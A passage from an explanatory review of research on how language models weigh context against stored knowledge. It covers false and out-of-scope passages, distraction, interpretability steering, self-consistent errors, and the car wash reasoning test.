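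The likely reason is that models can make this check when asked but don't make it every time they answer. The answering prompt did not mention scope, and the models had to reply with a single letter, so they could not write out a comparison of the dates first. The judgments also came from separate requests and did not affect the answers. Su and Cardie similarly found that models often recognised ambiguous questions when asked directly but usually answered them without mentioning the ambiguity. Wang and colleagues did not test whether models would make fewer errors if they had to judge the passage before answering in the same reply.

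### Instructions to use only applicable context

To keep a model from relying on passages that don't apply, Wang and colleagues told it to answer only from applicable passages, without outside knowledge, and to abstain if those passages were missing or in conflict. With out-of-scope context alone, matching wrong answers fell from 29.3% to 15.1%, but abstention rose from 12.2% to 77.9% and correct answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0%.

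For every 100 questions, the instruction produced a net increase of about 66 abstentions, which replaced about 16 wrong answers and 50 correct ones. The models were largely following the instruction, which was not to answer from memory. If an abstention counts as neutral, the trade-off is worthwhile only when a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a correct one does good. The trade-off would be better on questions the models couldn't answer unaided, because abstentions would replace more errors and fewer correct answers.

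The instruction also lowered accuracy when the prompt contained only the correct passage, from 98.7% to 91.3% over all 959 questions. Wang and colleagues changed several things in the instruction at once, so they can't say which part caused the drop.

An instruction of this kind stops the model from using what it remembers, which is its best defence against false context. The false passage about Nebraska matches the question exactly, so the only sign of an error is that the model remembers a different wage. Following the instruction in effect means giving the wrong answer, which models did 69.4% of the time, down from 75.4%. When a correct passage was also present, answers matching the false passage fell from 21.0% to 12.6%, but correct answers fell from 77.1% to 42.3% because models abstained when the passages conflicted.

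Other work on small models supports this. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested abstention instructions on passages in which a plausible wrong answer had replaced the correct one. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) cites evidence that an explicit instruction to abstain works well when the necessary information is missing but not when it is misleading, and reports a consistent result of its own. A model can detect a missing answer by reading the passage, but it needs other information to detect a false one.

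### Differences between models and sources

All six models were misled more often by false context than by out-of-scope context, though the two rates were close for OLMo 2 13B. Out-of-scope context misled OLMo 72.8% of the time and the other five models between 16.4% and 26.1% of the time. Excluding OLMo lowers the average from 29.3% to 20.6%. In Qwen3, the only family with several sizes, the rate at which false context alone misled the model rose with size, from 63.7% for the 8B version to 70.9% for the 14B and 85.4% for the 32B.

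The results varied even more by question source. The minimum wages come from FRED, a database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The other questions come from two existing datasets, SituatedQA and AmbigDocs.

| Source | What differs | Out-of-scope alone | False alone | False and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRED | Date | 35.9% | 98.5% | 36.1% |
| FRED | State | 31.0% | 99.6% | 33.9% |
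| SituatedQA | Date | 28.0% | 82.5% | 18.0% |
| SituatedQA | Place | 7.6% | 37.3% | 4.2% |
| AmbigDocs | Thing with the same name | 73.6% | 94.7% | 29.8% |

Out-of-scope context caused the most trouble on questions with shared names, the same kind of ambiguity as in the Cardinals question. The names themselves may not be the cause, because all the test questions with shared names come from AmbigDocs, which may differ from the other sources in other ways. For instance, context may override a model's answer about the population of a small township more easily than its answer about a well-known fact.

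The models had between 8 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is small by late-2026 standards. Wang and colleagues also switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode. Larger models, or models that reason before answering, might compare the dates and places without being told to. But each passage in the test was short and stated its scope plainly. A real document may give the year only in its title, or not at all, which makes a mismatch harder to notice.

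### Irrelevant text

In 2023, irrelevant text often affected language models' answers. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to easy arithmetic problems. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years. Jessica is 24, and an added sentence about the age of Claire's father doesn't change that. The researchers varied the topic, names and numbers in the added sentences, and counted a problem as solved only if a model answered every version correctly. By this strict standard, OpenAI's Codex and GPT-3.5 solved no more than 18% of the problems they had originally solved. The models did better when told they could ignore irrelevant information.

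Newer models are harder to distract. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 270 questions about long documents and added other documents that did not contain the answer. The table shows accuracy with the source document alone and with four others added.

| Model | Source alone | Four unrelated documents added | Four on the same topic added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.3% | 74.8% | 70.7% |
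| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3% | 71.1% | 72.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4% | 70.7% | 68.2% |

These differences are small and come from single runs, but chance does not easily explain GPT-5 mini's drop in performance with documents on the same topic. Sourati and colleagues likewise found that extra pages reduced the performance of GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models only slightly, as long as the necessary pages were also included.

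Distractors written to resemble the question can lower scores far more than unrelated text. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2025 on 11 sets of tasks. An unrelated document lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score by 9%, and text that a model had written to look relevant lowered it by 38%. The loss varied widely between tasks. On one set of questions that require combining several documents, the score fell from 84.0% to 33.0%, but on competition mathematics only from 87.7% to 83.2%. The average gives extra weight to low scores, which enlarges the overall drop. Instructions intended to reduce distraction had mixed results on two smaller models and sometimes made performance worse.

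How closely irrelevant context resembles the task seems to matter more than how long it is. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) found that filler without numbers did no measurable harm to arithmetic, filler with numbers did a little, and clauses that looked relevant did the most. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) added irrelevant rules to logic problems that required a short chain of deductions. Several open models still solved every problem with 128 irrelevant rules, while DeepSeek-R1 14B's accuracy fell to 65% with 64. *QMFOL* (2026) found that distractors hurt GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro less than most other models, and that 600 tokens of plain filler had almost no effect. GPT-5.4 solved one problem with five distracting rules that it had failed without them. The paper suggests that distractors can prompt deeper thinking, but a single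 case could just as easily be chance.

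## How models weigh context against what they learned in training

The same hint can reverse a model's answer to one question and barely affect its answer to another, partly because the model favours its default reading more strongly in some cases than in others. Suppose users who mean reading B are nine times as likely to give a certain hint as users who mean the default reading, A. A model that updates correctly multiplies the odds of B by nine. If it starts with 40% for B, the odds go from 40:60 to 360:60, and B reaches 86%. If it starts with 1% for B, the odds go from 1:99 to 9:99, and B reaches only 8%.

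Facts learned in training can limit the effect of context in the same way. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt containing the sentence "Harry hugged Voldemort", followed by a question about how friendly the two are. A model has learned a great deal about their enmity, so the hug should change its answer very little. The sentence "Susie hugged Alia" should have a larger effect, because the model knows almost nothing else about the pair.

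### Persuasion and susceptibility

Du and colleagues measure this with two scores. The *persuasion score* of a context *c* for a question *q* is

ψ(*c*, *q*) = Σ *p*(*a* | *c*, *q*) log₂ [*p*(*a* | *c*, *q*) / *p*(*a* | *q*)]

where the sum runs over all answers *a*. The score compares the model's answers given this context with its average answers over all the contexts in the study. It is zero if the two distributions are the same.

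The *susceptibility score* of a question is the average persuasion score of the contexts, weighted by how likely each one is:

χ(*q*) = Σ *p*(*c*) ψ(*c*, *q*) = *H*(*A* | *q*) − *H*(*A* | *C*, *q*)

The right-hand side is the average amount by which knowing the context lowers the entropy of the answer. (Du and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give nats instead of bits.)

Suppose one user asks which river runs through a little-known town and another asks which river runs through Paris. Each prompt also includes a sentence that is equally likely to be true or false.

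| Place | Sentence in the prompt | Chance of the right river | Persuasion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little-known town | True | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Little-known town | False | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| Paris | True | 99% | 0.04 bits |
| Paris | False | 91% | 0.02 bits |

If the model considers only two rivers for each place, the susceptibility score is 0.53 bits for the town and 0.03 bits for Paris.

Neither formula uses the correct answer, so a high score doesn't mean that the context helped. For example, the two sentences about the town have the same persuasion score. But if the model would have named the right river half the time without either sentence, the true sentence has an item-level effect of +40 percentage points and the false one has an effect of −40.

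### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Du and colleagues tested whether context changes a model's answer less when the question is about a familiar name. They used 122 kinds of question, such as what a country's official language is, each with 50 real names and 50 that GPT-4 had invented. They wrote 600 short sentences to put before the questions, some plain, some negated and some assertive ("Definitely, the capital of ..."). They ran the test on six versions of Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

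In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, answers about real names were significantly less susceptible to context than answers about invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds of open question and 61 of the 122 kinds of yes-or-no question. Du and colleagues suggest that in the remaining cases the model had learned little about the real names either. The smallest model showed no significant difference, and the gap generally grew with model size, probably because larger models have learned more about the real names.

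In Wang and colleagues' test of false passages, the largest Qwen3 model followed the passages most often, so a growing gap doesn't mean that larger models resist context in general.

Susceptibility also tended to be lower when a name and its answer appeared together more often in the training text, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Scores were consistently low for common pairs but ranged from low to high for rare ones. Nobody retrained the models with more or fewer mentions of a name, so the correlation doesn't show that frequent mentions cause lower susceptibility.

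Each name appeared in only six of the 600 sentences, so a susceptibility score mostly reflects the effect of sentences about other names. Sentences that mentioned the name being asked about were more persuasive than the rest for at least 95% of the kinds of open question. Assertive wording made a sentence more persuasive mainly for yes-or-no questions, possibly because a word like "definitely" pushes a model towards "yes" whatever the question. Du and colleagues looked only at the first token (a word or part of a word) of each answer, so answers that began with the same token counted as one.

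### Where default readings come from

The meaning a model assumes by default also seems to depend on what it saw most often in training. Sedova and colleagues found each model's default by asking it to group names by what they had in common, without telling it which meaning of each name to use. All six models treated surnames such as Ford and Boeing as companies, but treated names such as Jaguar and Apple as animals and fruit.

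When a question required the default reading, naming the type of thing raised the models' success rate from 85.4% to 99.0%. With the same hint, the models still made many more errors when a question required a different reading.

Without that hint, the only cue was the property the question asked for. A date of birth was enough for Tesla, Disney and Versace, where the person is more popular on Wikipedia than the company, but never for Boeing. Similarly, no model gave the gender of the mythological Amazons when asked for the gender of "Amazon". The company's Wikipedia page has had more than 38 million views.

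Wikipedia views are only a rough guide to what a model saw in training. Boeing the company gets only about 1.5 times as many views as its founder, which seems too small a difference to explain why the cue failed every time. The cue may have failed because writers usually give the founder's full name, so "Boeing" alone almost always means the company.

### How a word takes in its cue

A model can miss a clear cue a few words away, and the frequency of a reading doesn't explain why. *Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) proposes that the cue sometimes takes effect too late.

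A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's *representation*, which is a long list of numbers. A mechanism called *attention* lets a token take in information from the tokens before it. The word "bank" starts with the same representation in every sentence, and that representation comes to mean a river bank as it takes in information from earlier words such as "fishing". The tokens of a later question then take in information from "bank".

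Within one pass through the model, information moves only up the layers. If the model uses "bank" to process the question at layer 10, but represents it as a river bank only from layer 15, it has already processed the question with the wrong meaning. Lepori and colleagues call this the *race conditions hypothesis*, after the programming term for errors that occur when parallel processes finish in the wrong order.

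The tests mainly used Gemma 2 9B. In a typical prompt, the speaker was holding a fishing rod and saw a bank, and the model had to say whether the bank was a geographical feature. In a second version, it had to say whether the bank was a financial institution. The model had to answer both correctly, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Two other sets of prompts gave a country a new capital or indicated the gender of someone in a given profession.

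The model was almost perfectly accurate until Lepori and colleagues added random sentences from Wikipedia. Its accuracy fell to 50% on ambiguous words with three added sentences, and to 49% on renamed capitals with one. They chose these settings for closer study because accuracy near 50% had room to rise or fall.

Some of their tests only observed the model, while others changed its internal processing:

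| Test | Type of evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Measure attention to the ambiguous word | Correlation | It peaked in the middle layers |
| Track when the final answer becomes detectable | Correlation | Around layer 20, about halfway up |
| Have the model describe the word's representation at each layer | Correlation | Random sentences delayed the correct meaning |
| Block attention to the cue | Intervention | Accuracy fell, but only when the block was in the first half of the layers |
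| Block attention to the random sentences | Intervention | Accuracy rose, again only in the first half |
| Copy in the word's representation from a prompt without random sentences | Intervention | Accuracy rose |
| Copy the word's representation from a later layer to an earlier one | Intervention | Accuracy rose |

The model's description of a word can change from layer to layer. When the context indicated a source of water, the model described "spring" as a software framework at the bottom layer, as the season at layer 6 and as a natural source of water at layer 8.

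The last intervention in the table is the most direct test because it only makes a representation the model had already produced from the same prompt available sooner. This raised accuracy on ambiguous words by more than 30%. The gain remained when Lepori and colleagues kept the copied representation fixed through the layers in between, so extra processing did not cause it. Adding random noise instead helped very little, even with many attempts for each pair of questions.

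The direction of the gain is more informative than its size. Lepori and colleagues searched separately for layers that worked for each pair of questions, and no single choice of layers did as well on all of them. A working system would lack information about which word to correct and which layers to use. The results show that this kind of delay can cause errors, but not how many errors in ordinary use come from it.

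In these tests, the cue came before the ambiguous word. A cue that comes afterwards can't change the word's representation, because the model's attention covers only earlier tokens, so later tokens have to combine the two. Putting the cue first may therefore help, though Lepori and colleagues didn't compare the two orders.

A model can still misread an ambiguous word after writing down the right meaning. In a September 2024 conversation, Google's Gemini correctly took "bank" to mean a river bank in its first reply, then treated the same bank as a financial institution in the next.

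*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examines how models learn to connect an ambiguous word with the cue to its meaning. During training, the models' ability to tell meanings apart improved in sudden jumps. These jumps occurred when the models began attending from the ambiguous word to its cue, such as from "lamb" to "marinated". The timing is consistent with models using attention to connect words with their cues, but it is only a correlation.

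### When some examples are ambiguous

The examples a user gives to show a task can be ambiguous too, as in Tamkin and colleagues' test. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) studied how Gemma 2 2B handles such examples. Each prompt gave ten verbs, each in the present and past tense. Seven had the same form in both tenses, such as "put" and "spread", so they could also be examples of copying a word. The other three showed that the task was to give the past tense.

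The model was right 95% of the time. Bakalova and colleagues then blocked selected connections between parts of the prompt by replacing the information they carried with information from random words. When each pair could only contribute to the answer separately, accuracy fell to 56%, and most of the wrong answers were copies. Under the same restriction, the model still scored 93% on ordinary past-tense prompts. Restoring connections between neighbouring pairs raised accuracy on the ambiguous prompts to 68%, and restoring a larger set raised it to 89.9%.

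Information must therefore pass between the pairs, which could help in two ways. The model might use the clear pairs to interpret the ambiguous ones as examples of the past tense. Or it might add information about the ambiguous pairs to its representations of the clear ones, which then override the ambiguous pairs. Bakalova and colleagues tested these possibilities by replacing the representations of one kind of pair with versions from prompts that contained only clear or only ambiguous pairs.

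Replacing the ambiguous pairs made little difference, which rules out the first explanation. Replacing the clear pairs caused a drastic drop, even when the replacements came from prompts with only clear pairs. The clear pairs had to include information about the ambiguous ones in the same prompt.

A few clear examples can settle the task while the rest stay ambiguous, whereas an ambiguous word like "bank" itself has to take on the right meaning. This suggests that adding a clear example may be enough, without removing the ambiguous ones, though Bakalova and colleagues tested ambiguity on only this one task.

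### An internal control for using context

When context contradicts a fact the model learned in training, the model has to favour one of them. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, found that a single direction in a model's representations can control this choice. They gave models a false statement, such as "Paris is in England", asked where Paris is, and told the models either to use the context or to ignore it. Then they looked for the part of the representation that differed between the two instructions.

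In Llama 3.1 8B, they found it at layer 16. If **h** is the representation of the last token in the prompt and **u** is the direction, with length 1, the intervention is

**h**′ = **h** − (**u** · **h**)**u** + *c***u**

This replaces the representation's value along **u** with *c* and leaves everything else unchanged. With *c* = 6 the model tends to answer from the context, and with *c* = −6 from its stored knowledge.

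Minder and colleagues then removed the instruction and set *c* by hand. A version of Llama they had trained on the task gave the right answer for both settings on 83% of questions, compared with 95% with written instructions. The same direction worked on 73% of questions in the ordinary chat version, which had no training on the task. They found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. These interventions show that the direction affects the answer. Minder and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.908 between how well versions of a model did the task and how far apart the two instructions were along the direction, but this doesn't show that the separation improved performance.

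The control works best when the model can copy the answer from the context. It is less reliable if the context changes one step of a calculation and the model has to work out the rest.

In October 2026, Lou, Hu and colleagues confirmed in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* that a single direction in a model's representations can steer answers towards either the stored fact or a conflicting passage. They calculated this direction more simply, as the average difference between the model's representations of a question with and without the passage. The table shows how often the answer matched only the stored fact or only the passage, before and after steering towards that source.

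| Model | Stored fact | Passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7% → 56.8% | 49.4% → 55.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.5% → 54.6% | 36.7% → 56.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.8% → 80.9% | 52.6% → 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.2% → 59.0% | 45.8% → 60.2% |

On this test, the new direction moved answers further than Minder and colleagues' method did in all four models. Stronger evidence in the prompt also affected the answers, and at the highest of four evidence levels, Llama followed the context 73.5% of the time without steering.

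Lou and colleagues argue that the direction represents a choice between conflicting sources and not just a response to having any context, but the evidence is mixed. A direction calculated from irrelevant passages was very similar to the original and produced roughly half to four fifths of its increase in stored answers across four datasets. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from how the model responds to any added text.

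Some answers hardly change with steering. When a passage in one prompt falsely placed the George V Coast in Africa, the model answered "Africa" at every steering strength tested, although it had correctly answered "Antarctica" without the passage. Steering can also lower accuracy when the context doesn't conflict with stored knowledge. On questions that a model had answered perfectly without context, steering towards stored knowledge lowered accuracy to 81–98%, and steering towards context lowered it to 86–92%.

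Relying more on context does not necessarily make a model's answers more correct. Lou and colleagues' largest gain for Llama on realistic tasks was on RGB, where its score rose from 62% to 82%. But the passages in this test are deliberately false, and a model scores higher by following them. On CRAG, which scores factual answers based on realistic search results, Llama's score rose only from 23.7% to 25.8%. Controlling how much a model relies on context is useful only if something else determines which source to trust.

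### When context and stored knowledge work together

A single direction can show which of two conflicting sources a model relies on more, but often the sources agree or each supplies part of the answer. For instance, a passage might say that the football Cardinals play in Glendale, and the name of the stadium there might come from the model's stored knowledge. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2025) found that a single direction could not separate these cases, because a middling value might mean that both sources contributed a lot or that neither did. The paper used two directions, one for context and one for stored knowledge.

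In Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, setting the two values by hand produced the same answer as written instructions 83–96% of the time. Minder and colleagues studied only conflicts, so this result limits their account but doesn't contradict it.

Islam and colleagues also examined unsupported statements in answers based on documents. Stored knowledge accounted for 54% of the combined score in answers with such statements and 51% in answers without them. This difference is small and correlational, but an intervention supports it. When the researchers adjusted both values, the number of answers that another model judged to contain unsupported statements fell from 243 to 193 out of 450.

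*That's Deprecated!* (2025), which studies conflicts in writing code, found that the success of steering also depended on the task and on which source the researchers wanted the model to use. The paper suggests that how firmly a model learned the relevant facts may explain the difference.

### How far the findings extend to larger models

Some of these findings hold in moderately larger models. Lou and colleagues tried their direction on four larger models, and in most cases it moved answers the same way. Bakalova and colleagues found that the connections they identified in the 2B model accounted for at least 90% of performance in the 9B and 27B versions, though only on tasks without deliberate ambiguity. Lepori and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 2 13B as in Gemma 2 9B.

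Cues stopped mattering after around layer 10 in Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 in the 9B version. Lepori and colleagues suggest that this point may come later in models with more layers. Such models would then have more layers in which to use a cue to interpret a word, which could partly explain why larger models handle context better.

*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) covers the widest range of model sizes, from GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) to Qwen 2.5 32B. In all three models tested, the representations of an ambiguous word in two different sentences were furthest apart in the middle layers, then became more alike. But the next-word predictions differed most in the final layers. Swapping the late-layer representations between sentences changed the predictions, so the differences between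 them still affected the output, even though a standard measure of similarity made them look smaller.

However, some of Scott and colleagues' example sentences have the cue after the ambiguous word. The sentences in one pair are identical through "bank" and then continue with "for money" or "for fishing", so a model of this type must represent "bank" identically in both. Some of the differences measured in other pairs may therefore come from the word's position or the grammar around it.

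None of these experiments covers the strongest models of late 2026. Changing a model's representations requires access to its internal workings, which companies seldom give outsiders. Tests that examine only answers suggest that these models don't make the largest errors. One random sentence halved Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on renamed capitals, but four unrelated documents barely affected GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash in Luo and colleagues' test. The two tests used different tasks, though, and a model that reasons in writing before answering can also return to a cue it missed on the first pass.

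## Errors that stay the same when context is added

Some wrong answers hardly vary when a question is repeated. A model that always takes "the Cardinals" to mean the football team gives a baseball fan the same wrong stadium every time, and a model that has learned a false fact may repeat it just as reliably. These errors are hard to notice because many tools for catching mistakes work by detecting changes in the answers. Some are easy to correct by adding the right text, but text that corrects one error may not correct another.

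### Self-consistent errors

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) take a model's answer at temperature zero and then draw 15 more at temperature 0.5. They call an error self-consistent if all 16 answers are wrong and have the same meaning, and inconsistent if the temperature-zero answer is wrong but at least one sample differs from it in meaning.

Whether an error counts as self-consistent depends on the sampling settings. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 90% of the time at temperature 1 and the right one 10% of the time, and generates each answer in a single step. At temperature 1, all 15 samples would be wrong only 21% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the wrong answer's share rises to 98.8%, and all 15 would be wrong 83% of the time. A model can therefore make a self-consistent error on a question it sometimes answers correctly.

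Tan and colleagues counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors on trivia and science questions, using nine Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors were much rarer in larger models. Self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common, so they made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

Tan and colleagues then tested how well several methods detect each kind of error. The scores are AUROCs, which measure how often a method rates a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one, so guessing scores 0.5. The ranges cover four models and both sets of questions.

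| Method | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy of ten sampled answers | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Classifier that reads the model's representations | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| The same, plus a second model's representations | 0.79–0.88 | 0.89–0.95 |

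Semantic entropy does worst at detecting these errors, often worse than guessing. When every sample gives the same wrong answer, the entropy is zero. Many correct answers vary somewhat between samples and so have higher entropy, which leads the method to rate the wrong answer as safer.

A second model helps because models seldom share these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen 2.5 14B made a self-consistent error.

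### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, September 2026) tested whether a model that reasons before answering repeats its errors more. Qwen3's reasoning mode can be switched on or off without changing the model's parameters, so comparing the two modes isolates the effect of reasoning from differences in training. Althoubi drew eight answers to each question from the 8B and 32B versions, on five sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions.

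For each question with at least two wrong answers, the chance that two wrong answers drawn at random match is

*C* = Σ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

where *n* is the number of wrong answers, *n*ₐ is the number that give a particular wrong answer *a*, and the sum runs over the different wrong answers. If five answers are wrong and four of them match, *C* is (4 × 3) / (5 × 4), or 0.6.

Reasoning raised the average of *C* in all ten comparisons, typically by about 0.13. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard four-option science questions, it rose from 0.65 to 0.77 for the 8B model. Part of the increase could have come from comparing different questions, since models get fewer questions wrong with reasoning, and those are probably harder. But *C* also rose on the questions where both modes made at least two errors, in all nine comparisons that had enough of them.

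This weakens *majority voting*, which means sampling several answers and keeping the most common one. Voting works when the wrong answers differ from one another, because the correct answer can then win with less than half of the votes. Reasoning made the wrong answers agree more often, but it also cut the average share of questions on which fewer than half of the answers were correct, from 36.9% to 13.6%. On the main mathematics set, voting achieved about the same fraction of the possible accuracy gain with and without reasoning.

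Althoubi tried seven ways of giving more weight to confident answers, on eight models and five sets of questions, and none of the 280 combinations did significantly better than a plain vote.

Althoubi's measure covers only how similar the wrong answers are, not how often every answer is wrong. So reasoning could make self-consistent errors rarer even though the errors that remain are more alike.

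### Asking again and adding context

Resampling draws repeatedly from the same distribution, *p*(*a* | *q*). Adding a context *c* changes the distribution to *p*(*a* | *c*, *q*), which can make an almost certain answer very unlikely. The baseball fan may get the same wrong answer a hundred times, then stop getting it after adding "I mean the baseball team".

A self-consistent error shows only that the model is very likely to give a particular wrong answer to that prompt. To show that context doesn't correct the error, an experiment has to add relevant context and find that the error persists over repeated runs. Neither Tan and colleagues nor Althoubi did this, so their results don't show how many self-consistent errors context could correct.

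### The car wash question

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich (2026) asked each model the question ten times for Opper, a company that sells access to models. Five models always answered "drive", 15 sometimes did and 33 never did. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten. Ten runs are too few for firm conclusions about a single model, since one that answers "drive" 25% of the time has about a 6% chance of never doing so in ten runs.

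Of 10,000 people given the same two options, 71.5% chose "drive". Some models produced the right answer with strange reasoning. Perplexity Sonar's one correct run produced the argument that walking pollutes more than driving 50 metres because walking burns calories, which take energy to replace.

### Facts about the car, or a statement of the task

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, compared several additions to the question on one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the distance changed to 100 metres. The additions went into the *system prompt*, which holds instructions that come before the user's message:

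- **Role:** an instruction to act as an expert adviser.
- **Facts:** the user is Sarah, she is at home, and her 2022 Honda Civic is in the driveway.
- **Task steps:** an instruction to describe the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order. Job applicants use this scheme, called STAR, to prepare for interviews.

Jo ran each version 20 times at temperature 0.7. Whenever the model didn't recommend driving, Jo asked, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" The 95% confidence intervals below are exact binomial intervals for Jo's counts.

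| System prompt | Said "drive" | 95% interval | Corrected after the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 (0%) | 0–17% | 19 of 20 |
| Role | 0 of 20 (0%) | 0–17% | 20 of 20 |
| Role and facts | 6 of 20 (30%) | 12–54% | 14 of 14 |
| Role and task steps | 17 of 20 (85%) | 62–97% | 2 of 3 |
| Role, task steps and facts | 19 of 20 (95%) | 75–99.9% | 0 of 1 |

The facts probably helped. If they had no effect, a difference as large as the one between 0 and 6 correct answers would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The task steps helped more than the facts, and chance would produce that difference only about 0.1% of the time. Adding facts to the task steps raised the number of correct answers from 17 to 19, but that improvement could easily be luck.

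The version with facts is the clearest case here of relevant context failing to fix the error. The model was told that the car was in the driveway, but it still recommended walking or gave no clear recommendation in 14 of 20 runs. The prompt contained all the information needed, but the model still had to infer that the car itself had to make the trip.

Jo argues that the task steps work because they make the model write that step down. In all 17 correct answers, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash. In the three failures, it described the task in terms of the person. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the model generated the wording itself, and whatever led it to mention the car could also have led it to say "drive". The instruction also made the model write several sentences before recommending anything. Jo didn't test a version with only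 a request for step-by-step reasoning, which would have separated the two effects.

The one-sentence follow-up question corrected 19 of the 20 errors made without a system prompt (95% interval: 75% to 99.9%). These errors had looked completely stable under resampling because the model failed in every run. But the follow-up gives a strong hint by pointing out the contradiction, and with only two options, a model could switch to the right one just by reacting to the implied disapproval. Jo suggests that a neutral question such as "Are you sure?" would better test whether the model can correct itself.

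The experiment used one question and one model. It also had no version in which walking was the right answer, such as a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card. The task steps might have made the model say "drive" in that case too.

### The same instruction in a longer prompt

In March 2026, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) tested the task steps on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. One version used the original prompt of about ten lines. Two others put the steps inside a prompt of more than 60 lines from a job-interview coaching app, each with a different applicant's profile.

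| Prompt | Said "drive" | 95% interval | Mentioned that the car must be there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 100 of 100 | 96–100% | 100 of 100 |
| Long, first profile | 0 of 20 | 0–17% | 0 of 20 |
| Long, second profile | 6 of 20 | 12–54% | 7 of 20 |

Jo argues that the model errs because the long prompt makes it state a conclusion before it reasons. In a separate trial, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", then worked through the steps, including that the car had to be at the destination, and finally recommended driving.

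That response doesn't look typical. If the model had usually reasoned correctly after answering too soon, most responses would have mentioned that the car must be at the car wash, but few did. The long prompt, as printed in the paper, also has no explicit instruction to answer first; the closest is "Lead with specifics, not generalities". Other instructions in the prompt are to keep most answers to 30 to 60 words, which leaves little room for four steps, and to speak as a job applicant. Any of these instructions could have caused the drop, as could the prompt's length.

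Jo didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without a system prompt, so the newer model might have scored 100 out of 100 even without the task steps. Still, the two studies together suggest that an instruction can work well in a short prompt but fail when other text surrounds it.

### Whether the question is ambiguous

The person offers driving as an option, which suggests that the car is with them. This counts against the defense one could make of "walk", that the car is already at the car wash. *The Car Wash Test*, a newsletter article, makes a similar argument from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation. If a speaker mentions no unusual circumstances, the listener should assume the usual ones. Here, that means the person has the car, it runs and they want to wash it at the car wash nearby.

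On this view, the question has one plausible reading and an unstated premise. It also wouldn't count as ambiguous or incomplete under Naik and colleagues' definitions, because an all-knowing oracle would return exactly one answer. The people who chose "walk" may have imagined a different situation or answered quickly, and the survey doesn't show which.

Jo's results suggest that the model's errors don't mainly come from interpreting the question differently. The facts about Sarah's car establish that it isn't already at the car wash, but most runs with those facts still failed. By Jo's rough count, 70% of all the failures treated the question as one about distance, and another 20% added reasons such as saving fuel.

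### Right answers without the inference

A model that answers "drive" may have noticed that the car has to be there, or it may just tend to recommend driving. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the two Li teams cited earlier) distinguishes these two explanations by changing one detail so that the car no longer has to be there.

An initial experiment measured how strongly seven open models preferred walking over driving at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For a coffee shop 10 metres away, Qwen3 32B's odds of walking rather than driving were about 4,400 to 1. For a car wash at the same distance, they were about 130 to 1, so the purpose of the trip reduced the preference for walking, but far too little to change the answer. The shortest tested distance at which the model preferred driving was 2 kilometres for the car wash and 5 kilometres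 for the coffee shop. A model that treated the car's presence as a requirement would choose driving to the car wash at every distance.

GPT-OSS-120B, the only one of the seven models that usually answered correctly, had much the same pattern. Its initial preference for walking was so weak, about 2.5 to 1 for coffee 10 metres away, that a small shift was enough to produce the right answer. Susceptibility scores measure how far context moves a model's answers, so they would not show whether a model reached the right answer or only moved towards it.

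For a broader test, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday scenarios. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the requirement, because a person can carry a lamp. Human raters had to agree on the best action in each scenario. The table shows how often the July 2026 versions of five of the ten models chose that action.

| Model | Requirement applies | Requirement removed |
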